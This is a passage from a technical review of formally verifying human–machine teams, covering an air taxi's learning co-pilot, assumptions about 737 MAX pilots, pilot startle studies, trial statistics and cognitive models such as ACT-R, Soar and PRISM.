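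The architecture model includes the alert and the pilot's answer, but not the learning by which an answer changes the likelihood of the next alert. Ganeriwala and colleagues leave that to the particular learning algorithm. A proof in AGREE therefore cannot show that the co-pilot learns the pilot's actual preferences.

The display is supposed to let the pilot check this. Each sensor has a severity bar, and in the design a section of the bar is red if the co-pilot alerts at that level and green if it does not. But Ganeriwala and colleagues describe the colors on the experiment's display as green for no alert, white for a level 1 alert and red for a level 2 alert. Red therefore shows how large the error is in the experiment, rather than what the co-pilot has learned.

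### Rewards of plus and minus one

The co-pilot uses reinforcement learning, in which rewards raise or lower a score attached to each choice. It is designed to get a positive reward when the pilot accepts an alert and a negative one when the pilot rejects it. Pressing Disagree therefore both rejects the current alert and teaches the co-pilot to give fewer such alerts in future, even if the pilot pressed it only because GPS happened to be right this time.

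In the experiment, a script played the pilot and gave the co-pilot +1 whenever its decision matched the script's preference and −1 whenever it did not. The script could therefore penalize the co-pilot for failing to warn. But a real pilot can't reject an alert that never appeared, so a co-pilot that has wrongly learned not to warn may get no feedback that would correct it.

Neogi and colleagues report 50 trials of AHMIIAS's learning with a scripted pilot. After about 35 trials, the score for alerting settled near 1.70 and the score for not alerting near −1.60. The result was sensitive to the starting values, and the researchers had no firm rule for when to end training, a decision Neogi and colleagues call "more an art than a science". A real pilot who met one suitable error a week would need about eight months to give 35 answers, so much of the training would probably have to happen in a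 simulator. False alarms fell when the co-pilot could learn different preferences for different phases of flight, but it then needs more answers.

A co-pilot that is still learning does not always make the choice with the higher score, because it has to try the alternatives. One of the methods the team tried, the Boltzmann policy, chooses "warn" with probability

P(warn) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w − d)/T))

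where w and d are the scores for warning and not warning, and T is a "temperature" that controls how much the co-pilot experiments. With scores of 1.70 and −1.60, a temperature of 1 gives a warning 96% of the time, and a temperature of 5 only 66%. At 0.1, the co-pilot practically always warns. Its behaviour therefore depends on whether anyone has turned the temperature down, as well as on what it has learned.

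### Preferences that do not match

Ganeriwala and colleagues conclude that their co-pilot successfully learned the pilot's preferences for all three sensors. Their published results don't support this, because they describe the preferences in two incompatible ways. A table lists a preference for each sensor and level, while the description of the experiment has the scripted pilot expecting a warning whenever the error is at level 2 or above (a value of at least 9). The scores they quote for warning at a low error level, presumably level 1, fit neither description completely:

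| Sensor | Preference in the table | Scripted rule | Quoted score for warning at a low level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | warn at level 1, not at level 2 | warn at level 2 only | – |
| Lidar | warn at both levels | warn at level 2 only | −1.00 |
| IMU | warn at neither level | warn at level 2 only | 0.95 |

According to the table, the pilot wants low-level warnings for Lidar but not for the IMU. However, the Lidar score is as strongly against these warnings as a single penalty could make it, and the IMU score is strongly in favour. Somebody may have swapped the two sensors' labels, since exchanging the scores would make both agree with the table. The scores would still disagree with the scripted rule, which never requires a warning at level 1. The GPS preference is odd in itself, because few pilots would want to hear about a small error but not a larger one.

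The experiment suggests that rewards change the scores, as they should in a reinforcement-learning program. But the script always responded and used fixed preferences, so the experiment could not show how the co-pilot handles the unresponsive pilot from the fault analysis. Ganeriwala and colleagues leave adapting to different pilots for future work. Until then, a pilot starting a shift might get the alerts that a colleague preferred.

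### What a proof about a learning co-pilot covers

Davis reports, as do Neogi and colleagues, that the team added a function to the co-pilot that learned an early-warning threshold for one potentially unreliable sensor, and proved that the resulting system met each of its requirements. Neither account lists the requirements or specifies whether the co-pilot in the model was still learning or had fixed preferences. If the requirements included the original rule that only the pilot's agreement can change the active sensor, the verified system cannot have had the five-second switch.

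The difference between learning and fixed preferences determines how long a proof stays valid:

| What the analyst puts in the model | What a successful proof covers |
|---|---|
| the preferences at the end of training | that one trained co-pilot, until it learns something new |
| preferences that can change in any way at any step | every co-pilot that training could produce, including one that is still learning |
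| the learning algorithm and the pilot's answers | the same, and possibly whether the co-pilot learns what the pilot wants |

Fixed preferences would have been the easiest to check with the project's tools, because an analyst could give priority to whichever rule had won. The 2021 translator had only two levels of priority, so it could not express a score of 1.70. The team planned to extend it to support learning.

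Letting the preferences change freely would give a much stronger result for little extra work. The model checker would treat each of the six preferences as an input that can be "warn" or "do not warn" at any step, and would need no scores, rewards or temperatures. This errs on the safe side, like Rushby's loose autopilot model, provided the rest of the model is accurate. The search would include the co-pilot that never warns at level 1 or level 2. To judge whether that co-pilot is acceptable, engineers would have to work out how far off course a level 2 error can take the aircraft.

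## Testing the assumptions about operators against real people

The five-second switch covers a pilot who does not answer, but most proofs about human-machine teams still depend on what the operator does. They usually assume that the operator notices the signal, understands it, answers in time, judges correctly and follows the procedure. The table applies these five assumptions to the original air taxi design and to property 8, its limit on using an unreliable sensor.

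| Expectation | In the air taxi | Does property 8 need it? |
|---|---|---|
| notices the signal | the pilot sees the alert about GPS | yes |
| understands it | the pilot realises that the alert calls for an answer | yes |
| answers in time | the pilot presses Agree or Disagree one step later | yes |
| judges correctly | the pilot agrees only if GPS really is wrong | no |
| follows the procedure | the pilot chooses a new landing site as soon as the options are ready | no |

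The formula for the pilot combines the first three expectations in one line, although a real pilot could fail to meet any of them, for different reasons. Property 8 can hold even if the pilot judges incorrectly, but the passengers' safety depends on that judgment.

According to *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, safety analysis has traditionally treated the operator only as someone who reduces hazards that arise elsewhere. Boeing's analysis of the 737 MAX treated pilots this way.

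### Four assumptions about 737 MAX pilots

The 737 MAX's engines are larger than its predecessor's and tend to push the nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing compensated with MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), software that moves the horizontal stabiliser to bring the nose down. A high reading from just one of the two angle-of-attack sensors could activate it, even if that sensor was faulty. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

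Lion Air flight 610 crashed after such a fault on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019. All 346 people aboard the two aircraft died.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), it classified this hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The classification relied on four assumptions about pilots:

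- They readily recognise the unwanted movement and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- They need no exceptional skill or strength to do so.
- They act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls, for example by re-trimming the aircraft.
- They follow the emergency procedures they have memorised.

Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, and guidance from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), allowed them.

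Boeing also tested pilots in a simulator, where it made the stabiliser move as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column get heavier and saw the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause this movement. On the real flights, the false reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeeds and altitudes shown on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed.

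| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | countered several nose-down movements, switched off the electric trim, switched it on again, then off for good; worked through three checklists | landed |
| Lion Air 610 | countered more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes, but not the last few completely | crashed |
| Ethiopian 302 | countered the first movement partly and the second fully, then switched off the electric trim, but the aircraft was still out of trim; the electric trim was apparently on again shortly before the crash | crashed |

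The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently from one another and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. The crew that landed found the right switches only after several nose-down movements, and then briefly reversed the decision to use them. A test that recorded only whether the crew eventually recovered would have counted this flight as a success.

This was a conventional safety assessment, but its argument had the same form as a formal proof from contracts: if pilots respond as assumed, an MCAS fault is no worse than "major". Formal verification alone would not have corrected the mistake, because an analyst can write "the pilot re-trims immediately" as an operator assumption and the prover will accept it.

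The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. Under the first two, Boeing, and then the makers of all other large US-certified aircraft, would have to revisit every assessment that assumed immediate and correct pilot action, consider all the alerts that could accompany the fault, and change the design, procedures or training where necessary. In the third, the NTSB asked the FAA to notify foreign regulators. In two more, it called for validated methods of testing assumptions about pilots, and for rules that require their use. The last two concerned displays that show pilots which action to take first when several alerts sound together.

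Robert Sumwalt, chairman of the NTSB, said that both Boeing and the FAA had been wrong about how crews would react. As early as 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had found no method for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design.

### Pilots who did not expect the failure

Boeing's simulator test left out the confusion, and other simulator tests can leave out the surprise. Kinney and O'Hare gave pilots in a simulator both an expected and an unexpected engine failure, and recorded their flying, eye movements and heart rate. According to PsyPost's *Eye tracking study shows how unexpected aviation events can disrupt*, nobody crashed after the expected failure, but only 54.5% landed safely after the unexpected one. (This percentage would fit 6 pilots out of 11, or 12 out of 22, so the sample was probably small.)

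During the unexpected failure, the pilots spent less time looking at their instruments and more looking outside. An air taxi pilot who did the same could miss an alert on the display when a sensor fault made it important.

People can also miss signals for reasons other than surprise. In the Pennsylvania State University drone simulation that Neogi and colleagues describe, software agents did the monitoring instead of people, and no arrangement of them detected a failing battery perfectly. Accuracy depended on when the agents checked and which of them had the relevant information, and telling an operator to pay attention would not solve either problem.

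Understanding a signal can take longer than noticing it. *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals* (2025) cites a laboratory experiment in which surprise interrupted the activity of 78% of participants for almost a second, and another in which it slowed reactions by up to 700 milliseconds compared with a control group. Either delay would fit easily into the air taxi's five seconds, but a pilot may also need to form a new mental model of what is happening, which could take much longer.

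Training can help pilots manage startle and surprise. The research centre NLR and the airline KLM developed a short technique for this on behalf of EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator. Forty KLM pilots, all volunteers, took the training and flew test scenarios in simulators. According to EASA's *Startle and Surprise Effect Management*, the trained pilots gathered information and assessed the situation better after unexpected events, and classroom teaching with simulator coaching worked significantly better than classroom teaching alone. An assumption about operators might therefore hold at one airline but not another, so it should specify the pilots' training.

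### A button press during a false stall alarm

*Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026) probably describes the experiment most similar to responding to an air taxi alert. Twenty-six professional pilots, with about 8,600 flight hours on average, each flew eight scenarios alone in a moving simulator of a light twin-engine aircraft. Six of the scenarios included something startling or surprising. In one, a bird strike set off a false stall alarm and the stick shaker, much as the faulty sensors did on the 737 MAX.

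The pilots also heard a number in their headsets every two and a half seconds. They clicked a button once if it was odd and twice if it was even, a choice roughly as simple as the one between Agree and Disagree. Chen and colleagues subtracted each pilot's reaction time on the runway so that naturally slow pilots did not distort the result.

One experiment with pilots distinguished startle, a bodily and emotional response to something sudden and intense, from surprise, which comes from an event that does not fit a person's expectations. Pilots who reported more startle answered more slowly, but there was no significant link between surprise and reaction time.

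This suggests a trade-off for designers, since a louder alert is easier to notice but may startle the pilot and delay the answer. The finding about surprise is less reassuring than it looks, because the pilots had heard definitions of startle and surprise beforehand and had good reason to expect something unusual. Chen and colleagues want more realistic ways of surprising people in experiments.

### Judgement, practice and procedure

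A pilot who answers promptly can still give the wrong answer. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a review of automation bias that found that people using an imperfect decision aid miss problems it does not flag and follow its wrong advice. Experts do this too, and neither training nor instructions have prevented it. If Lidar and the IMU share an error, an air taxi pilot with this bias would press Agree and give up the only correct sensor.

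Relying on automation may also weaken the skill needed to check it. Gan and Gan describe a 2025 study of colonoscopies at several hospitals, where doctors looked for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. After the hospitals introduced AI assistance, the detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so the drop may reflect a loss of skill or a change in the doctors' effort or their patients. In aviation, a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots found that recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total flight experience.

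Gan and Gan also modelled an organisation that decides how much practice to pay for. In their example, the organisation catches 99.3% of errors while the best automated checker is working, compared with 86.8% for the worst. But with the best checker it stops paying for routine practice, so its staff catch only 21.5% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 75.0% with the worst. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real organisation. Still, they suggest that a test of today's pilots could overestimate how well pilots perform after years beside a reliable co-pilot, so engineers would have to repeat the test periodically.

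*Recovery from startle and surprise* surveyed 239 airline pilots about the Reset Method, a procedure they use in service to recover from unexpected events. The pilots felt that it reduced stress and improved their mental preparedness, but they did not apply all its steps equally. One reason they gave for not using it was the urge to act quickly, and some found it hard to fit into time-critical situations such as emergency landings. These self-reports may not match what pilots do in the cockpit, but they support letting the operator in a task model skip whole steps, as Bolton's attention method does.

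### Turning an assumption into a test

None of these studies tests the air taxi's operator assumption directly. To do that, engineers first have to make "the pilot responds to alerts" specific enough for a trial to contradict it:

| Part of the claim | Example for the air taxi |
|---|---|
| signal | an alert about GPS appears on the display |
| response | the pilot presses Agree or Disagree |
| time limit | five seconds |
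| operators | pilots who would fly the aircraft in service, including some who are out of practice |
| conditions | an approach between tall buildings, with radio calls and every other alert that the fault would cause |
| acceptable failures | fewer than 1 in 100, with 95% confidence |

The time limit has to match the proof. AGREE's steps have no fixed length, so "one step later" can be tested only after somebody decides how many seconds a step represents.

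Experience with the 737 MAX suggests that tests should create a fault at its source. To test a GPS fault, engineers should corrupt the simulated GPS signal and let the aircraft's systems react, instead of just showing the pilot the alert. The pilot then experiences whatever else the fault sets off, including effects that nobody listed beforehand.

The results should include the whole distribution of response times, because the mean can be within the limit even when some responses are not. Suppose 100 pilots each receive one alert, and 95 answer after 2 seconds and five after 12 seconds. The mean is 2.5 seconds, half the 5-second limit, yet 5% of the pilots exceeded it. A proof that assumes every response is within the limit does not cover those five cases.

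### What 300 clean trials can support

Suppose instead that every pilot answers in time. This does not establish a failure rate of zero, because rare failures might not show up in the trials. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

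p ≈ 3/n

With 300 trials and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. If the true rate were higher, 300 trials without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. A single failure would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

The trials also have to be independent. Thirty pilots who each receive ten alerts do not provide 300 independent trials, because a pilot who misunderstands the first alert may misunderstand the other nine. Repetition also removes the surprise, so engineers may need 300 pilots to observe 300 surprised responses, far more than most experiments have. If all 26 pilots in a study like that of Chen and colleagues responded correctly the first time, the failure rate could still be as high as 11%. With 40 pilots, as in the KLM experiment, it could be as high as 7%.

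Aviation targets are much stricter than this. In US and European practice, a "catastrophic" failure of a large airliner's systems should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and a "major" one less than about once in 100,000. Demonstrating a rate of one in a billion by testing alone would take three billion trials without a failure.

These targets are set per flight hour, while the trials measure missed responses per alert, so fewer trials are needed than the targets suggest. Suppose GPS becomes unreliable once in 1,000 flight hours and the pilot fails to answer at most 1% of the alerts. Unanswered alerts would then occur at most once in 100,000 flight hours, so 300 trials without a missed alert could be just enough if an unanswered alert is a "major" hazard. If it is catastrophic, the pilot may miss at most one alert in a million, and showing that would take three million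 trials without a miss. No simulator programme could provide that many, so the design has to tolerate a pilot who does not answer. Researchers could run millions of trials on computer models of how pilots think, but they would first have to test the models against people.

### From a failure rate to a proof

The proof itself shows how a measured failure rate affects the team. AGREE established that

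(pilot's assumption ∧ other contracts) → team property

If the team property fails on some flight, then either the pilot's assumption or another contract must have failed on that flight. Therefore

P(property fails) ≤ P(pilot's assumption fails) + P(another contract fails)

If the co-pilot and the sensors always satisfy their contracts, the last term is zero, and the chance of a violation is at most the chance that the operator assumption fails. The bound does not require the failures to be independent, as with the probabilistic contracts for a neural network.

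Both sides of the formula have to cover the same period. If a pilot doesn't answer 1% of alerts and a flight has up to five, the assumption fails on at most 5% of flights. The 1% also has to come from situations where the sensor really is failing.

The bound can be far too pessimistic if the assumption is stronger than the proof requires. For example, the air taxi's formula also rules out unprompted answers, so a pilot who sometimes presses Agree by accident would raise the measured failure rate without endangering property 8. Engineers should therefore remove any parts of an operator assumption that the proof doesn't use before they test it.

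### A robot that hands over a table leg

In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) combined formal verification, simulation and experiments with people, and used each to correct the others. Their robot, BERT 2, helps a person assemble a table. It picks up a leg, holds it out, and lets go if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. One requirement was that at least 95% of handovers succeed, with a lower standard of 60% for research use.

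They first modelled the task in PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. In the model, the person always behaved correctly and each sensor was right 95% of the time. PRISM gave a success rate of 99.9995%.

A more detailed simulation succeeded in only 80 of 100 attempts, because the robot sometimes dropped the leg. The formal model did not include drops, but the simulation exaggerated how often they happened. The real robot dropped the leg three times in 100 attempts to pick it up and carry it.

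Ten volunteers then attempted ten handovers each, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. The robot dropped the leg twice, lost track of its position three times, and failed to detect the person's pull seven times. In all seven, the volunteers had followed the instruction to pull gently, but they had pulled more gently than in other attempts.

Putting the measured sensor errors into PRISM barely changed its answer. The model let the robot take new sensor readings until it ran out of time, with a fresh chance of success each time. But the measured rates described whole handovers, including any repeated readings. Webster and colleagues changed the model to one reading per sensor for each handover, and added the dropped legs and a rare software crash that had turned up in the simulation:

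0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880

The factors are the chances that the robot detects the pull, locates the hand, keeps its grip and does not crash. The result matches the 88% in the experiment, and a retuned simulation gave 87.8%.

A model of the air taxi's pilot could contain the same mistake. Suppose a pilot answers 90% of alerts within five seconds, and an analyst enters this as a 90% chance of answering in each second. The model would predict that the pilot answers 99.999% of alerts within five seconds. But a pilot who misses an alert in the first second because they are looking for the landing pad will probably still be looking for it a second later.

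The final agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because Webster and colleagues had adjusted the model and the simulation to fit the experiment. Predicting the results of a second group of volunteers would have been a better test. Eight of the ten volunteers worked in or studied robotics, and all of them practised until they had succeeded three times in a row, so factory workers might do worse.

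The disagreements were probably more useful. One requirement was that the robot hands over the leg if the person is ready. The robot met it in all 446 simulated tests that covered it, but in only 88 of 98 with real people. In the simulation, "ready" meant that the sensors reported a ready person, so a sensor error could never count as a failure. The experiments never tested another requirement, that the robot keeps hold of the leg if the person is *not* ready, because the volunteers were always ready. Like a vacuous proof, a report of no violations there would not have shown that the robot keeps hold when it should.

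### Trials of the air taxi

AHMIIAS also combined proofs with simulation, but its assumptions about the pilot remain largely untested. Neither Bhattacharyya and colleagues nor Ganeriwala and colleagues report a trial with human pilots, and Neogi and colleagues, in their account of the project, mention only the scripted pilot used to train the learning co-pilot. The simulations therefore provide evidence about the co-pilot's program, but not about whether pilots notice its alerts or respond to them in time.

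After the 737 MAX accidents, regulators asked two committees of the engineering body SAE to address the assumptions about crews used in safety assessments. According to Neogi and colleagues, manufacturers test crews' reactions under their own internal procedures, but in 2025 the aviation industry still had no established guidance on how to validate these assumptions or what evidence is sufficient. An SAE subcommittee had begun drafting reports on the subject. Neogi and colleagues expect the need for guidance to grow, because designers of new human-machine teams can't rely on decades of experience with ordinary cockpits.

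The AHMIIAS team already has much of the equipment for a first trial. In its simulator, a human pilot can answer the co-pilot on one screen, and a tester can use a second screen to add an error to the GPS position during the flight.

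## Modelling how operators think and how often they err

The AHMIIAS model of the pilot is a formula about answering alerts. It doesn't represent vision, memory or competing tasks, so it can't show why a pilot might miss an alert or how often that would happen. A cognitive model, which is a computer program that simulates a person perceiving, remembering and deciding, might show both. Engineers could put it in place of the ideal operator and check a design against the delays and mistakes it produces.

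### What a model of an operator can contain

In *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, Timothy Wang and Alessandro Pinto compare models of operators for use in aviation. These are the main kinds:

| Model | What it represents | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Task model | the steps towards a goal | experts' knowledge of the procedure |
| Cognitive architecture | perceiving, remembering, choosing and acting | facts and rules for the task, and settings such as how fast memories fade |
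| Workload model | demands on sight, hearing, thought and movement | a list of tasks, with their durations and how demanding they are |
| Attention model | where the operator looks | for each part of the display, how much it stands out, the effort of looking there, how often it changes and the cost of missing a change |
| Random process | the chance of each next action | records of what operators did |
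| Belief logic | what the operator knows and believes | rules for what the operator concludes from each signal |

A task model contains mistakes only if an analyst or a translation program adds them, whereas in a cognitive model mistakes can arise from simulated mental limits, such as fading memory. Wang and Pinto consider this an advantage, but warn that the extra complexity makes cognitive models harder to verify. They also find general-purpose architectures laborious to set up and rather brittle. Random processes are easier to build but transfer poorly between tasks.

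The standard version of belief logic has a different weakness, because it assumes that a person who knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them. This is unrealistic for a pilot in an emergency. Researchers have nevertheless used a belief logic to reproduce the conclusion that the pilots of Air France 447 believed none of the signals on their displays just before the plane crashed in 2009.

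Wang and Pinto compare twelve formal models. Five handle time, three handle beliefs, and only one handles probabilities. None comes with an integrated set of tools. They recommend describing operators with contracts, as AHMIIAS does, but workload makes this difficult. Two tasks that a pilot manages easily one at a time may be too much together, so researchers often have to collect new workload ratings for each combination.

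### Simulated memory as a network of clocks

ACT-R is a cognitive architecture that psychologists use to test theories of how people solve a task. An ACT-R model has facts, such as "seven follows six", and if-then rules. About every 50 milliseconds it checks which rules match the current situation and carries out one of them. Some rules request a fact from memory, which takes extra time.

The review *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* (2020) says that ACT-R and Soar lack a formal definition, so a modeller must translate them before a verification tool can read them. This was already out of date for ACT-R, because Gall and Frühwirth had defined its core mathematically and translated it into a logic-based programming language in *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R* (2017).

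In *On Formal Verification of ACT-R Architectures and Models*, Langenfeld, Westphal and Podelski translate ACT-R into timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. Each fact and each rule becomes a small automaton, and a few more represent the architecture. When a rule requests a fact, each fact automaton checks whether it matches the request. After a delay, a matching automaton delivers its fact. If several match, Uppaal explores every possible choice.

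Their purpose is to find programming errors. A psychologist who compares a faulty ACT-R model with experimental data may reject a good theory or accept a bad one. They look for three kinds of defect:

- The model gets stuck before it has finished the task.
- It fails to recall something the theory predicts, or recalls something the theory rules out.
- It cannot complete the task in the time that real participants took.

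To see how large a model Uppaal could handle, they used one that adds two numbers by counting up, and then a published model of spatial reasoning:

| Model | Time (seconds) | States |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 facts, 9 counting steps | 2.7 | 165 |
| 1,000 facts, 999 counting steps | 254.8 | 29,931 |
| 1,000 rules, as many counting steps as possible | 11.9 | 17,230 |
| spatial reasoning, about 40 rules | 0.146 | 701 |

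These are good results for a laptop, and the last shows that the method works on a real research model. Uppaal proved that this model never gets stuck, for any combination of two premises and a conclusion. But counting is a favourable test, because each step leads to the next and adds only about 30 states. A radio call or another alert can interrupt a pilot at any step, and each interruption adds a new branch to the search.

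The automata also have perfect memory, so any fact that matches a request is available. In ACT-R itself, the person may be unable to recall a rarely used fact. Langenfeld and colleagues argue that defects found under perfect memory remain when memory is imperfect, so it makes sense to remove them first. A model that passes with perfect memory may still fail when forgetting is included. Langenfeld and colleagues also translated the rules by hand.

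The timing check tests only whether the simulated person *can* finish in time, but the operator assumption in a proof about an air taxi is that the pilot *always* does. An analyst could check this stronger property on the same automata, but would first have to write an ACT-R model of the pilot.

### Learning a driver by asking questions

A translated ACT-R model is too big for some purposes. One is strategy synthesis, in which a program computes what the automation should do instead of checking a design that somebody has already made. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, doubt that current algorithms could do this with a full ACT-R model as timed automata. They learn a much smaller model from the simulation's behaviour. (HCPS stands for human-centred cyber-physical systems.)

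Their simulated driver follows another car along a single lane. The driver watches the time headway, which is the gap between the cars divided by the driver's speed, and chooses an acceleration:

change in acceleration = k₁ × (change in headway) + k₂ × (headway − desired headway) × (time elapsed)

The constants k₁ and k₂ determine how strongly the driver reacts to a changing gap and to a gap of the wrong size.

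The team applies active automata learning to this driver, as others have to running software. The learning program presents a sequence of headways, each at one of four levels, and records which rules the driver used and what acceleration resulted. The driver's response depends on earlier headways as well as the current one. For example, the driver chooses an acceleration of 0 if the headway stays at level 1, but −3 if it has just gone from level 2 to level 1. The program puts two histories into the same state if the driver responds identically to any headways that follow. It then compares the resulting model with the simulation on random sequences and corrects the model where they differ. The finished model had 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each combination of state and headway level.

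Next comes a game. The automation is one player, and the other controls everything else: the driver, the car ahead and errors in the headway sensor. A winning strategy keeps the car safe whatever the second player does. Uppaal computed one with three modes:

| Mode | When it applies | What the automation does |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | no warning limit crossed | applies the driver's acceleration |
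| Advisory | a warning limit crossed | prompts the driver to check the headway again |
| Intervention | a critical limit crossed | makes the car brake |

Uppaal had to guarantee only that the car stays behind the one ahead until it reaches its destination, if it ever does. A car that stops and never arrives would satisfy this, as would one that follows a few centimetres behind. Hajnorouzi and colleagues also want the automation to intervene only when necessary, but the formula they publish for the game omits this requirement.

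They describe the strategy as safe under all admissible human behaviour, which in this case study means the behaviour of one simulated driver. The learned model is deterministic, so the same sequence of headways always produces the same response. It does not represent other drivers who react later or prefer a shorter gap. Its outputs also include the mental rules the driver used, which no sensor in a car can record, although the team suggests estimating a driver's state from cues such as gaze.

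The full method also tests the strategy with the original ACT-R driver. If the strategy fails, the learning program uses the failing runs to improve the model. Hajnorouzi and colleagues had not yet applied this loop. They show seven rows from simulation traces, three of them marked Nominal, a mode in which the car should do what the driver chooses. In two of those three rows, however, the driver chose −2 and 0 while the car's acceleration was 1. This may be because the columns record different moments. The team added the timing by hand and acknowledges that the method still needs trials with people.

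### A probability in place of a yes or no

Langenfeld and colleagues point out that a small change to their automata would let recall sometimes fail. An ordinary model checker would then reject the property "the pilot always answers the alert", giving as a counterexample a pilot who never remembers what the alert means. This result would be correct but not very helpful, because it would hold for any cockpit.

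Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely the failure is. In a tool such as PRISM, which also checked the table-assembly robot, the modeller attaches a probability to each change of state. The simplest kind of model is a discrete-time Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Here is a chain for an alert, with invented numbers and steps of one second:

| Current state | Probability of moving on | Probability of staying |
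|---|---|---|
| alert shown | 0.6, to "noticed" | 0.4 |
| noticed | 0.7, to "answered" | 0.3 |
| answered | – | 1 |

After one second, the pilot has noticed the alert with probability 0.6. The chance of being in "noticed" after two seconds is 0.4 × 0.6 for a pilot who has only just noticed, plus 0.6 × 0.3 for one who noticed earlier and has not answered, or 0.42 in all. Continuing in this way gives:

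| Seconds | Not noticed | Noticed, not answered | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| 2 | 16% | 42% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 22.2% | 71.4% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 4.7% | 94.3% |

In PRISM's notation, the question is

P=? [ F≤5 answered ]

and the result is 94.3%, so the pilot misses the five-second limit 5.7% of the time. Without a time limit, the probability of an answer is 1. An ordinary model checker would still report a failure there, because a run in which the pilot never notices is possible, even though its probability is zero.

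The result depends heavily on the input values. If a busy pilot's chance of noticing in each second is 0.3 instead of 0.6, only 70.8% of answers arrive in time, and the failure rate is about five times as high. If experiments can only place the chance of noticing between these two values, the calculation can only give a range of 71% to 94%.

The result also depends on the chain's structure, which gives the pilot a fresh chance of noticing every second. The same assumption made the first model of the table-assembly robot misleading. If one pilot in ten is so absorbed in the landing that they notice nothing on the display for five seconds, adding a state for this lowers the result to 0.9 × 94.3%, or about 85%. A cognitive model might show which distractions last and therefore which states the chain needs.

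According to PRISM's bibliography, Bolton, Riabova and colleagues have proposed using cognitive models with this kind of analysis to estimate human reliability. Their 2023 paper concerns negative transfer, in which habits learned on one system cause errors on another, and would apply to a pilot who changes aircraft types. Wang and Pinto's survey describes a different use, in which researchers modelled a drone's operator as a Markov chain and computed a controller for the drone based on that model.

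### From Soar to PRISM

Deriving a chain from a model of how somebody thinks is much harder than inventing one with three states, and members of the AHMIIAS group have since worked on the problem. *Formal Analysis of Stochastic Cognitive Models*, a 2026 paper by Ganeriwala, Chambers and colleagues listed in Soar's *Publications*, presents a framework for translating Soar models into PRISM.

The AHMIIAS translator has two levels of priority, so it would turn a co-pilot that warns the pilot 96% of the time into one that always warns or one that may or may not warn. A PRISM model can keep the 96%. The survey mentions an earlier project that had already translated a Soar model, in that case of air traffic procedures shared by people and automation, and checked its safety as the automation took on more of the work.

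The paper belongs to MATRICS, a project on mixed reality, which uses headsets and similar equipment to add virtual objects to a person's view of the real world. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funds the project through its *Intrinsic Cognitive Security* programme. It wants guarantees that mixed reality systems limit attacks on the user's mind before soldiers come to depend on them. According to Iowa State University's *MATRICS*, an attacker could flood the display with information to cause motion sickness, plant real objects that clutter the display, or overwhelm the user with false alarms.

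Collins Aerospace leads MATRICS and Florida Institute of Technology takes part, as in AHMIIAS. Florida Tech's *Bhattacharyya Receives DARPA Funding to Help Combat Cybersickness* puts the budget at $8 million. In the first phase of the 36-month programme, teams build the models and prove the guarantees. In the second, they use prototypes to test whether the guarantees are useful. A parallel project, VeriPro, has $9 million. George Washington University's *Enhancing the Security of Mixed Reality Technologies* explains that few models exist for reasoning about how such attacks affect people.

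An attacker makes greater demands on a cognitive model than a faulty sensor does. Sensor failures aren't timed to exploit the user, so the average rate of missed alerts is informative. But an attacker will look for the moment when the user is most likely to miss an alert, so the model has to be accurate for that moment. Probabilistic tools can represent such an attacker. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks* (2016) treats a person and a robot as two players who take turns, and an attacker could be a player too. However, these models grow quickly, and some in that study ran to 100,000 lines.

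### Three toy models in a common form

Soar and ACT-R share many parts, including a working memory, a long-term memory and rules that act on them. The Common Model of Cognition is a proposed standard that captures these shared parts. In a study of brain scans, it explained the connections between brain regions much better than several alternatives. This result supports the model's general structure but provides little evidence about whether a particular model of a pilot is right.

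In *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition*, which they presented at a conference in 2025, Ganeriwala and colleagues use the Common Model as a halfway point between cognitive architectures and nuXmv. The compiler they plan would turn one description of a task into a Soar program, an ACT-R program and a model to verify. The three toy models they translated by hand each have a Soar and an ACT-R version:

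| Model | Task |
|---|---|
| Hungry-Thirsty | eat if hungry, drink if thirsty, and eat first if both |
| Fan Effect | decide whether a sentence such as "A hippie is in the park" is one the model has learned |
| Water Jug | measure out 2 litres with a 3-litre and a 5-litre jug |

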